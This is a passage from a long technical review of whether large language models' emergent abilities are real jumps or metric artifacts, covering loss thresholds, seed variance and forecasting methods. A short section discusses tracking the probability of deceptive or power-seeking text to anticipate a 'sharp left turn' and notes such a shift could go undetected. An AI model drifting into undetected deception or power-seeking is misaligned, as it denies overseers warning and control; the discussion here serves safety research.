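The average probability of the correct option is 0.25 for any model that ignores the question, however it spreads its guesses, which makes it the better metric here. It began to rise only when the loss fell below the threshold, and this supports Du and colleagues. But they overstate this when they say that no improvement is real while the Brier score is above 0.75. As the last row of the table shows, an overconfident model can have a Brier score well above 0.75 and still do better than guessing.

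The objection also applies to Schaeffer and colleagues' test on LaMDA, in which emergent abilities on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the plotted scores were divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score of 0.25 on a task about Swahili and English proverbs would otherwise be implausibly good. If so, uniform guessing scores 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. By this standard, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing.

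If Du and colleagues are right about the scaling, most of the smooth LaMDA curve lies where the Brier score can improve without any knowledge of the answers. Overconfidence probably wasn't hiding such knowledge in the smaller models. An overconfident model that knew some answers would still have had an above-chance multiple-choice grade, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose these tasks because the smaller models' grades showed no such ability. The LaMDA result therefore shows that the smaller models' probabilities were changing gradually, but not that the models were getting better at the tasks. It also doesn't show that the ability arrived suddenly, because a single model above the guessing level is little evidence about the shape of the curve. This problem doesn't affect the GPT-3 arithmetic results, because those tasks aren't multiple choice.

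Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to using only the log-probability of the correct option. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues had found in 2023 that this kind of measure improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the wrong options also became more probable, and the probabilities of right and wrong options began to diverge only at the end of training. A model learning what an answer to such a question looks like will make every option more probable.

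### What kind of change happens at the threshold?

Du and colleagues describe their result with a formula. If L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold and f is a function that grows as L falls, then:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

The formula allows either a jump or a kink at the threshold. If f were already well above zero just below the threshold, the score would jump there. Scores instead climbed gradually from chance, so the curve has at most a kink. It could also be a tight but smooth bend, because checkpoints spaced 43 billion tokens apart are too far apart to tell the two shapes apart.

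The kink would also appear on a chart of score against model size. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues write the loss as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove. The threshold then lies at:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With η at 2.2, α at 0.3 and L∞ at 1.7, for example, the required model size is about 10 times N₀. If poorer data raised L∞ to 1.8, the same ability would need a model about twice as large, at 21 times N₀. This could be why abilities emerge at different sizes in different model families. It is hard to check, though, because losses on different training texts or with different tokenizers are not comparable, so we can't use a loss of 2.2 in these models to infer the threshold for GPT-3 or PaLM.

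Neither of the main sources of metric artifacts explains the flat stretch well. Unlike exact match on long answers, the probability of one option out of four responds strongly to improvement even at chance. If the log-probability of the correct option rises by only 0.1 relative to the other three, its probability goes from 0.25 to 0.27. MMLU also has enough questions (14,042) to make a 2-point gain easy to see, since the standard error of accuracy near chance is about 0.4 percentage points.

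A more serious rival explanation is that the models were learning the multiple-choice format. A model that knows a fact but cannot match it to the right letter from A to D will do no better than chance. Once it learns to use the letters, its score will start to reflect knowledge it had been building up all along. The jump at the threshold would then be a real change in test-taking rather than in knowledge of law or history.

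The best evidence against the format explanation comes from RACE, a reading comprehension test. Like MMLU, it consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and Du and colleagues prompted the models with worked examples on both. Scores on RACE and a similar test in Chinese rose from the start, so the models could already use much the same format when their loss was above 2.2. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU scores rose later because the test is harder, since it requires broad knowledge while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer. The gradual climb on MMLU also fits the format explanation poorly. If a model had accumulated knowledge for a long time and then quickly learned to use the answer letters, its score should have jumped to match what it knew.

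GSM8K has no answer options, yet its scores started to rise at about the same loss. If all four thresholds are artifacts, they therefore need two explanations, the multiple-choice format for the exams and exact-match scoring for the word problems, and the two effects must happen to coincide near a loss of 2.2. This is possible, since 2.2 is only an approximate reading of four curves. Du and colleagues didn't score the same exam questions without answer letters, which would have tested the format explanation directly.

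### Kinks in the loss and scores that fall first

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, accepts that some abilities look smooth under another metric but gives several counterexamples. One is a BIG-Bench task involving the International Phonetic Alphabet (symbols for how words sound), where cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On another task, modified arithmetic, the loss is only slightly smoother than the ordinary score.

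The phonetic task is a good kind of counterexample because cross-entropy has no cutoff, so the metric is unlikely to have created the kink. But Wei identifies the kink by looking at a plot, and as with GPT-3's arithmetic, a steep but smooth change between two neighbouring models would look the same.

Wei also shows BIG-Bench tasks on which metrics with partial credit still rise sharply, at the same model size as the original score. This is weaker evidence, because a metric with partial credit can still miss some kinds of progress. Small models that all write something irrelevant will score near zero on a metric that compares their text with the target, even if the right answer becomes steadily more probable from one model to the next.

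On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. Wei doubts that a different metric or chart would make such a curve look smooth or predictable. He is right about the fall, which no rescaling could have created, but the suddenness of the recovery may be an artifact. Suppose five successively larger models give the correct option of a two-option question probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55. The probability starts to recover with the fourth model, but accuracy is 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, so it shows no recovery until the fifth.

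His last example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It makes small models do worse and large models do much better. This change matters to anyone who uses the models, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in performance. Performance with and without the prompting can follow two smooth curves, and the better method changes where they cross.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

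Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for curves that fall before they rise and for some that stay flat. They tested 56 models from families such as Llama, Pythia and Qwen on six multiple-choice tasks where emergent abilities appear.

Their metric is a variant of the Brier score that ignores how a model divides its probability among the wrong options. The score is −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options, so higher is better. Under this metric, performance on a set of Persian-language questions improved smoothly with training compute. On MMLU and on an arithmetic task, performance still rose sharply past a certain amount of compute.

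The sharp rise on arithmetic depends on how Wu and Lo scored the correct option. When they used its plain probability instead of its share of the probability across all the options, only MMLU still rose sharply. They prefer the share because it follows accuracy more closely. For arithmetic, the plain probability seems just as reasonable, since someone who asks for a sum usually doesn't supply four possible answers. But on the hardest questions it is close to zero for every option, so it may hide a real change there. MMLU rises sharply under both measures, which agrees with Du and colleagues' result even though Wu and Lo used publicly available models with many different training recipes.

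They then sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the easiest questions, scores first rose with compute, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest, they fell and then rose, in a U shape. At low compute, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the compute level where scores on the easy questions started rising again, because both groups were then improving.

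For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. For the hard ones, they suggest models of intermediate size favour a distractor. Their example is a question about where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. They say small models overlook the "doesn't" and favour the answer that would be right without it. On average, the small models gave that answer a probability of 0.29 and the correct one 0.18. But they also gave 0.29 to another wrong answer, that heat doesn't flow from cold to hot "ever", which fits the negated question quite well, so overlooking the negation can't be the whole explanation.

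The sorting also has a more general problem. Wu and Lo define a question's difficulty by the average score of the models below the threshold, then plot those same models' scores on each group. This can produce both patterns even among models that do no better than chance. Suppose a small model and a large one give every option a probability of 0.25, while a medium one gives 0.7 to an option picked at random and 0.1 to each of the others. The medium model will be right on a quarter of the questions, and the sorting will label these easy. As the models get larger, the probability of the correct option goes 0.25, 0.7, 0.25 on the easy questions and 0.25, 0.1, 0.25 on the rest. The overall average is 0.25 for all three models.

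Wu and Lo's sample questions seem to have this problem. They list six easy MMLU questions with the probabilities from three Pythia models, which have 70 million, 160 million and one billion parameters. On a question about what people make from cacao seeds, the models give "chocolate" probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32, in order of size. Over all six questions, the correct answer gets 0.28, 0.57 and 0.30 on average. It is more likely that the middle model guesses confidently, and that these are questions it happened to guess right, than that the largest model knows less.

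Wu and Lo sorted the questions in three tasks without emergent abilities the same way, and the opposing trends did not appear. This supports their account but doesn't settle the matter, because random guesses affect the sorting less when even the smaller models know some of the answers. Using one set of models to sort the questions and another to draw the curves would remove the problem. Until someone does that, the flat stretch on MMLU may come from two real trends that cancel out or from models that are guessing. The sharp rise in the overall score is real either way, because it doesn't depend on how anyone sorts the questions.

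### Sudden changes within a single training run

Researchers can save and test a model as often as they like during a single training run, so studies of one run avoid the gaps between model sizes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all cases of emergence. They cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The survey relies on the papers by Du, by Wu and Lo and by Kangaslahti, and shares authors with two of them, so it isn't an independent check on their results. Apart from grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training examples, the clearest case in the survey is the formation of induction heads.

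An induction head is a part of a network that continues repeated patterns. If the text so far is A B C A B, it uses the first A B to raise the probability of C. To track this ability, Catherine Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how much the extra context improves the model's predictions. This metric is continuous, but it changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as induction heads formed. The overall loss had only a small bump.

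This is good evidence of a sudden change in an ability, because the model makes better use of earlier text afterwards. Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the cause by altering the architecture so that a single layer could form the necessary circuit. One-layer models then gained an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. But the change happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a doubling of the amount of training, so "abrupt" here means a steep rise. Barez and colleagues add that, in controlled experiments, many heads develop this behaviour gradually, and the overall change is sharp because their contributions add up.

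A second example comes from models that learn to fill in missing words. Angelica Chen and colleagues found that the loss, a continuous metric, dropped sharply as attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed. Accuracy on a grammar test improved later. Suppressing these heads delayed that improvement, so the ability depended on them.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) makes a similar claim on weaker evidence. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write text in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but several statistics of the model's text changed together between about steps 230 and 250. The average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked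 and then fell sharply.

Hong and Hong's main statistic is the index of dispersion. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each window and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. For rare events that happen at random, the result is 1. The index for correct words fell from near 1 to below 1, while the index for incorrect words rose from below 1 to near 1. Hong and Hong interpret this exchange as a reorganization of how the model forms words, and they say their metrics are continuous and avoid the artifacts Schaeffer and colleagues described.

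The exchange would happen even without any reorganization, though. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p). The index is then 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from near 0 towards 1, the index for correct words falls from near 1 and the index for incorrect words rises towards 1, as Hong and Hong observed. Their other main statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, also depends on p, so it isn't separate evidence.

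The method also involves thresholds. A word counts as correct only if every character is right, which is exact match applied to single words. The model also appears to have written whichever character was most probable, and this choice can flip when two probabilities change only slightly. The brief peak in the variety of misspellings is harder to attribute to thresholds, and something about the model's writing did change at that point. But the study measured properties of sampled text, not performance on a task, so it shows a sudden change in the text's statistics but not clearly one in ability.

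*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. If a model learns a hundred skills suddenly but at different times, and each accounts for a hundredth of the loss, the total loss falls in a hundred small steps that look like a smooth curve.

To find such steps, they developed POLCA, a method that splits the change in loss between checkpoints by example and by the direction in which the model's parameters can move. For each example and direction, it multiplies the distance the parameters moved by the slope of the example's loss in that direction, then adds a correction for curvature. Adding up the results over training gives one curve for each example and direction. A clustering program then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

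They tried this on a three-layer network with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers, measuring every 20 training steps. When they grouped examples by ordinary loss, digits that require carrying a 1 made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%. They found what they call hidden breakthroughs in 36% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. On English text from Wikipedia, a larger three-layer network produced groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

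This doesn't show that the network suddenly learned to carry. For the examples in these groups, the ordinary loss, which measures how well the network predicts the right digit, stayed much smoother than the POLCA curves. The sudden changes were in one component of the loss, and movement in other directions offset them. The 36% figure is also weak evidence of suddenness. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most, and call it hidden if it comes, on average across the group, after the overall loss has levelled off. Even a smooth curve bends most somewhere, so their definition depends on when a change happened, not how sharp it was. Their plots do show some abrupt changes in how the network reduces its loss, but someone who tested its addition at every checkpoint might not have noticed them.

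## Do repeated training runs jump at the same scale?

Repeated training runs often do not jump at the same scale. Of two models of the same size, trained on the same data, one can learn a skill that the other doesn't because they started from different random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to defend a third position in the debate, which is that a single run may either learn a skill or fail to, while the chance of learning it rises smoothly with model size. A chart with one model per size would then show a real jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck.

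### Adding 40-digit numbers

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer starting with the units digit, and markers showed which digits line up. Earlier work had found that transformers with both aids could handle 10 to 15 more digits than they had trained on.

One series of models had six layers with 1 to 12 attention heads each, and the other had 1 to 12 layers with eight heads each. At each size, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models that differed only in their seed and tested each on 64,000 sums, enough to detect small differences in accuracy. The smallest models all failed on 40-digit numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of runs at low accuracy and another at high accuracy.

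A second task, counting from one number to another, gave similar clusters with 250 seeds per size. Zhao and colleagues picked out the seeds with the most sudden and the most linear curves. Seed 93 stays low and then jumps, while seed 205 improves at a nearly constant rate. But they explain in a footnote that using the same seed at two sizes does not give the two networks related starting weights. Each curve is therefore a series of independent draws, and nothing about seed 93 made it prone to jump.

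### Why the most common score leaps

The table illustrates this with four invented model sizes. Failed runs score 0%, and successful runs all score about the same.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Score of a successful run | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| B | 45% | 60% | 0% | 27% |
| C | 55% | 75% | 75% | 41% |
| D | 70% | 90% | 90% | 63% |

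The most common score jumps from 0% at B to 75% at C because successes outnumber failures at C but not at B. The share of successes rises by only 10 points between them, and the average score by 14. A researcher who trains one model per size and gets four successes will see a gradual curve of 40, 60, 75 and 90%. Another who gets two failures and then two successes will see 0, 0, 75 and 90%, which looks like emergence.

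About half of such one-run charts would instead show a larger model failing where a smaller one had succeeded. A curve like that would not fit the 2022 definition, so anyone collecting examples of emergent abilities would tend to leave it out and keep the curves that happened to jump once.

Zhao and colleagues' addition results follow the pattern in the table. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both changed gradually at the size where the most common score jumped. Although 20% is a threshold, most cutoffs between two well-separated clusters of scores would count the same runs as successes.

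On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. The accuracy of successful runs (those above 50%) kept rising throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success. A similar change in the chance of success could also explain other scores that fall before they rise. Unlike Wu and Lo's explanation, this one does not require easy and hard questions to follow different trends.

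### Clusters in language models

Training hundreds of language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, which produces token probabilities, with random ones. Then they trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They describe 80 runs per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some results.

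With 5% MMLU data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0% on the MMLU test. With 10%, they split into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or more. With over 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models reached that level with only 10%, and split into clusters at lower proportions.

A score of 0% on a four-option test is much worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models in the low cluster failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The split is therefore mainly between models that had relearned the format and models that had not, so it is weak evidence on whether knowledge of law or history arrives all at once. Wu and Lo's metric, which compares only the probabilities of the four letters, might not separate the two groups at all.

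In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each and scored them on MMLU in two ways. The models averaged 25.9%, which is about chance, when they had to choose a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the same models averaged 37.5%, and that score had climbed steadily during training. A single 13-billion-parameter model jumped on the lettered version at around 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous metric. These results are more direct evidence for the format explanation of the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, because the 7-billion-parameter models could often pick out the right answer before they could give its letter.

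Zhao and colleagues' third experiment used small models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead of the main one will produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit every question in the training data, but only moving the main auxiliary works on the test.

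Across 80 seeds, three-layer models formed one cluster at about 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, and a few consistently applied the wrong one. Bimodal scores on this task therefore don't separate models that learned something from models that learned nothing.

### Could the metric have created the clusters?

Exact match on a 40-digit sum magnifies small differences between runs, so it might split a single group of similar models in two. To check, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error measure. For each test sum, they took the highest loss on any token in the answer, then averaged over all the sums:

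error = average over sums of (highest loss on any token)

The worst token matters because one wrong digit is enough to fail exact match. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.999 to 39 digits of an answer and 0.05 to the remaining one. The average loss per digit is only 0.08, which hides the likely mistake, while the highest loss is 3.0. The highest loss has no cutoff and changes continuously, even when a different digit becomes the worst. The addition runs still formed clusters when measured this way.

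A continuous metric can still produce an artifact by splitting one cluster of runs into two. Suppose each run is scored by the probability it assigns to a single correct answer, and the log-odds of that answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of being right and being wrong) follow a single bell curve across seeds, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The probability of the right answer would then be below 0.1 in 29% of runs and above 0.9 in another 29%, but between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 8%.

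This is a problem for another measure that Zhao and colleagues report, the lowest probability on any token, but less of a problem for the loss. In the same example, the loss would have one peak near zero and a long tail, so two separate peaks in the loss are better evidence of two kinds of run.

For the MMLU and grammar experiments, the researchers also applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss. The test finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest difference between the two. For the smaller Qwen model with 10% MMLU data, a single-peaked distribution would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. The two humps are therefore unlikely to come from how they smoothed the plot, though the test does not show how many clusters there are or what caused them.

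Exact scoring can also hide clusters of runs. With 5% MMLU data, most runs had near-zero accuracy, but their losses fell into separate groups. The distribution of training-data loss across 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. Runs that looked alike by training loss had therefore learned different things.

### The size at which success becomes possible

In the addition experiment, no run could add 40-digit numbers with fewer than three layers in one series, or fewer than two heads per layer in the other. At those sizes, a cluster of highly successful runs abruptly appeared, already well separated from the failures. Zhao and colleagues had thought the scores might instead spread upwards gradually and split later. They interpret the size at which the cluster appeared as the minimum capacity for the skill. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, when success had become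 more likely than failure.

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent below some scale and present above it, and addition does require a minimum capacity. But a chart with one run per size will often overestimate this minimum, because the smallest models that can learn addition usually don't. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a smooth trend can lie behind a sudden curve. In these repeated runs, however, the smooth trend is in the chance that a run succeeds, which rescoring a single model's answers with a continuous metric would not reveal. To forecast performance at a larger size, a researcher would need to predict both how often runs succeed and how well the successful ones do.

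The evidence for a sharp minimum is weaker than the evidence for clusters. Model size changes in coarse steps, because layers come in whole numbers and going from one head to two roughly quadruples the weights in each layer. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If 1% of runs at some size succeed, there is a 13% chance that 200 runs will include no successes. An appendix also lists two-layer models among the most clearly bimodal on addition, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of three layers.

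### Evidence from fully trained models

A more basic limit of the Qwen experiment is that it measured how a damaged model recovers a skill. The original models could already answer MMLU questions, and the reset left most of their weights unchanged. A model learning the skill for the first time may behave differently.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided this problem by studying the Pythia models, whose checkpoints are public. They used ten complete training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model was given a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply that number. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned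 it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

The rise within a run was also steep under a continuous metric. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post on the same work, describes a 410-million-parameter model whose probability for the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6. Baherwani and colleagues traced such rises to attention heads that had learned to attend to the relevant tokens, such as the previous occurrence of a number. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a rise into the one just before it, which recovered most of the improvement.

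They suggest that each head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. If each head had a 5% chance, at least one would succeed in 34% of runs with 8 heads, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. The chance of success would grow smoothly with size even though each discovery is sudden. Their results are less tidy because the tasks usually needed several heads with complementary patterns.

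Their main results also use a single prompt per task. The same model learned different prompts of one task at different times, so its average score over many prompts would rise less steeply. In a follow-up with several copying prompts, only seven of the ten largest models solved them all. For most of training, the checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, which is too far to distinguish a jump from a steep rise.

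On ordinary benchmarks, the same Pythia runs look much more alike. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained most of the runs, found in *PolyPythias* that accuracy at each size was generally consistent across seeds. They flagged only two of the 50 runs as outliers, for scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. That check would miss an even split, because if five runs score 0% and five score 100%, every run is only one standard deviation from the average. But the ranges they plotted were mostly narrow. The runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, so models with similar totals got different questions right. Runs can therefore score alike on a benchmark that covers many small skills even if each skill depends a good deal on luck.

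Results for larger models are mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite Madaan's study as evidence that runs can vary widely even at larger scales, but the final scores of its ten 7-billion-parameter models had standard deviations of about 2 percentage points or less. These models are a weak test because they still scored at chance on lettered MMLU and 4% on GSM8K, two of the datasets where Du and colleagues found thresholds. The jump at 13 billion parameters came from one run. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when they saw the data in the same order, but these differences don't necessarily mean that the scores form clusters.

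Some sudden changes also happen at a consistent point in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared three seeds in each of six training set-ups and found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point for every seed.

Data on thousands of public models can't settle the question either. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Sun and Wang, who fitted trends to collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. An average over so many models would look gradual even if each skill appeared suddenly, because it would appear at different sizes in different models.

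None of these studies repeated the training of a frontier model. A model with far more capacity than a skill requires should learn it with almost any seed, as the larger Pythia models did with copying. The seed therefore probably matters little for a frontier model's basic abilities. It could matter more for the hardest skills a model of that size can learn, which are also the most likely to look like breakthroughs.

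## Does a smooth metric give warning of a jump?

A smooth metric gives warning of a jump only if someone can convert it into the score that jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's work supports the claim that a smoothly changing quantity often underlies a sudden jump in a score. It is a separate claim that someone tracking that quantity in small models could have predicted when the jump would come. Since 2023, researchers have forecast several such jumps, some quite accurately, though mostly in models that already existed.

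### The early-warning argument

On seven BIG-Bench tasks, scores turned sharply upward at some model size, while the log-likelihood of the correct answer rose smoothly. In 2022, some people interested in alignment concluded from this that we might be able to see a sharp left turn coming. Developers could measure the probability a model assigns to text that shows deception, power-seeking or situational awareness, and notice it rising while the model still almost never wrote such text. They could then try out countermeasures before the behaviour appeared.

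Critics replied that no point on the smooth line marks the jump. If the log-likelihood per character goes from −1.5 to −1.2 to −0.9 over three models, we can't tell from those numbers whether accuracy will jump at −0.8 or at −0.3. Defenders answered that predicting the jump also requires details of the test, such as the length of the answers and the number of steps that have to succeed. They suggested an experiment in which someone who hasn't seen the large models' scores tries to predict them from the small models' results. They also narrowed their claim, saying that the trend indicates whether a behaviour will eventually appear, but not when.

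The narrower claim has a selection problem. People looked at the log-likelihoods of these seven tasks because the scores had jumped. To use log-likelihood as a signal, they would also have to look at tasks whose scores stayed flat. If log-likelihood rises just as smoothly on those tasks, we cannot use a smooth rise to predict which score will jump next. A similar rise on those tasks seems quite likely, because larger models get better at producing coherent text of every kind, including text that describes bad behaviour.

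A flat line is not very reassuring either, because the prompt can cause it. On Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench task about who is telling the truth, PaLM models of every size scored about 50% with the standard prompt, the same as guessing. With a prompt that made them reason step by step, accuracy rose with model size from about 45% to about 100%.

### What a substitute metric is worth

Wei's first argument about smooth metrics is that exact success is often what we care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit is arbitrary and doesn't help them. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it isn't evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model.

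His second argument is that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let us predict the score that matters, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He had seen loss fall in small models, but even that hadn't let him forecast the larger models' scores. He says OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but that nobody can predict some other behaviours even from models with half the compute.

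Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports a similar objection from Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. She considers the abilities still unpredictable because the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

Long arithmetic answers are about the easiest case to forecast, because we know the parts of the answer and can at least estimate exact match from the accuracy per digit. Boaz Barak points out on the blog Windows on Theory that we may not know how to decompose a task before someone has solved it, and this applies to the cases people worry about most. For instance, we can't forecast whether a future model will prove an open conjecture by tracking the log-probability of the proof, because nobody has written the proof yet.

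### Why the right answer's probability is not enough

Even when the correct answer is known, the probability a model assigns to it may not determine the score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how the link between compute and performance weakens on multiple-choice tests. For each question in twelve benchmarks, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in each of five families.

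ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, illustrates the result. When the score was the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation again.

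Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the other three get 0.2 each, but incorrectly when one of them gets 0.6. Now suppose the correct option's probability among all possible outputs is 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 across three models. If the strongest wrong option's probability is 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, the third model answers correctly. If it is 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12, the third model answers incorrectly, even though the correct option's probabilities are the same in both cases.

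Averaging over many questions does not cancel this out, because accuracy on each question depends on that question's most probable wrong option. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question too. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this might be possible because the probability of wrong options also tends to rise with compute. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left the forecasting to future work.

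The Brier score can make a sudden curve look smooth, but it does not restore the predictability lost in converting log-probabilities to a multiple-choice score. This complicates Schaeffer's 2023 case against emergence.

### Measuring very small success rates

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) keep the metric that people care about and measure it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

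They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. If the loss on every token of the answer follows a power law with the same exponent, the success rate for a model with N parameters is:

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

This is the same exact-match curve as in Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's model. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line, since log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α log N. Hu and colleagues fitted such a line to each question, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and extended it to 2.4 billion. For questions too hard for the small models, they used the loss on the correct answer instead, after measuring on easier questions how loss related to success. So a smooth metric helped here, once they had calibrated it against real successes.

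The table shows the predicted and actual success rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter models. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and in Emoji Movie the model has to name the film that a row of emoji represents. Errors are relative to the actual rate.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on the mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
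| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.31% | 0.26% | 19% |

These results are impressive, but they extrapolate only a short way. The target model is 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times the compute. It still fails at least 94% of the time, so the forecasts stop well before the part of the curve that looks like a jump. The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a 25% success rate from guessing hides tiny improvements.

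Hu and colleagues also found that improvement accelerated on five of eight tasks that required picking up an unusual pattern from examples, so a straight line through the small models would have forecast too low a score for the large ones. They prove that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the power law, cannot explain this acceleration, because the hardest step would eventually slow improvement on the whole task.

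Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several ways of solving a task, and that one that barely works in small models could improve faster than the rest and take over. Until then, the success rate reflects the older method, so measuring it more precisely would reveal very little about the new one. They fitted this explanation to the curves afterwards, with 20 questions per task, and did not use it to predict anything. Still, it describes how a sharp left turn could go unnoticed even with excellent measurements.

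### Making the task easier

Other researchers get a signal from weak models by helping them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They describe accuracy as a flat line followed by a slope:

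accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score improves, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. With D fine-tuning examples, they found that E is roughly k(log D)^a + C, where k, a and C are constants. They fitted this curve to models with various amounts of fine-tuning, then extrapolated it down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

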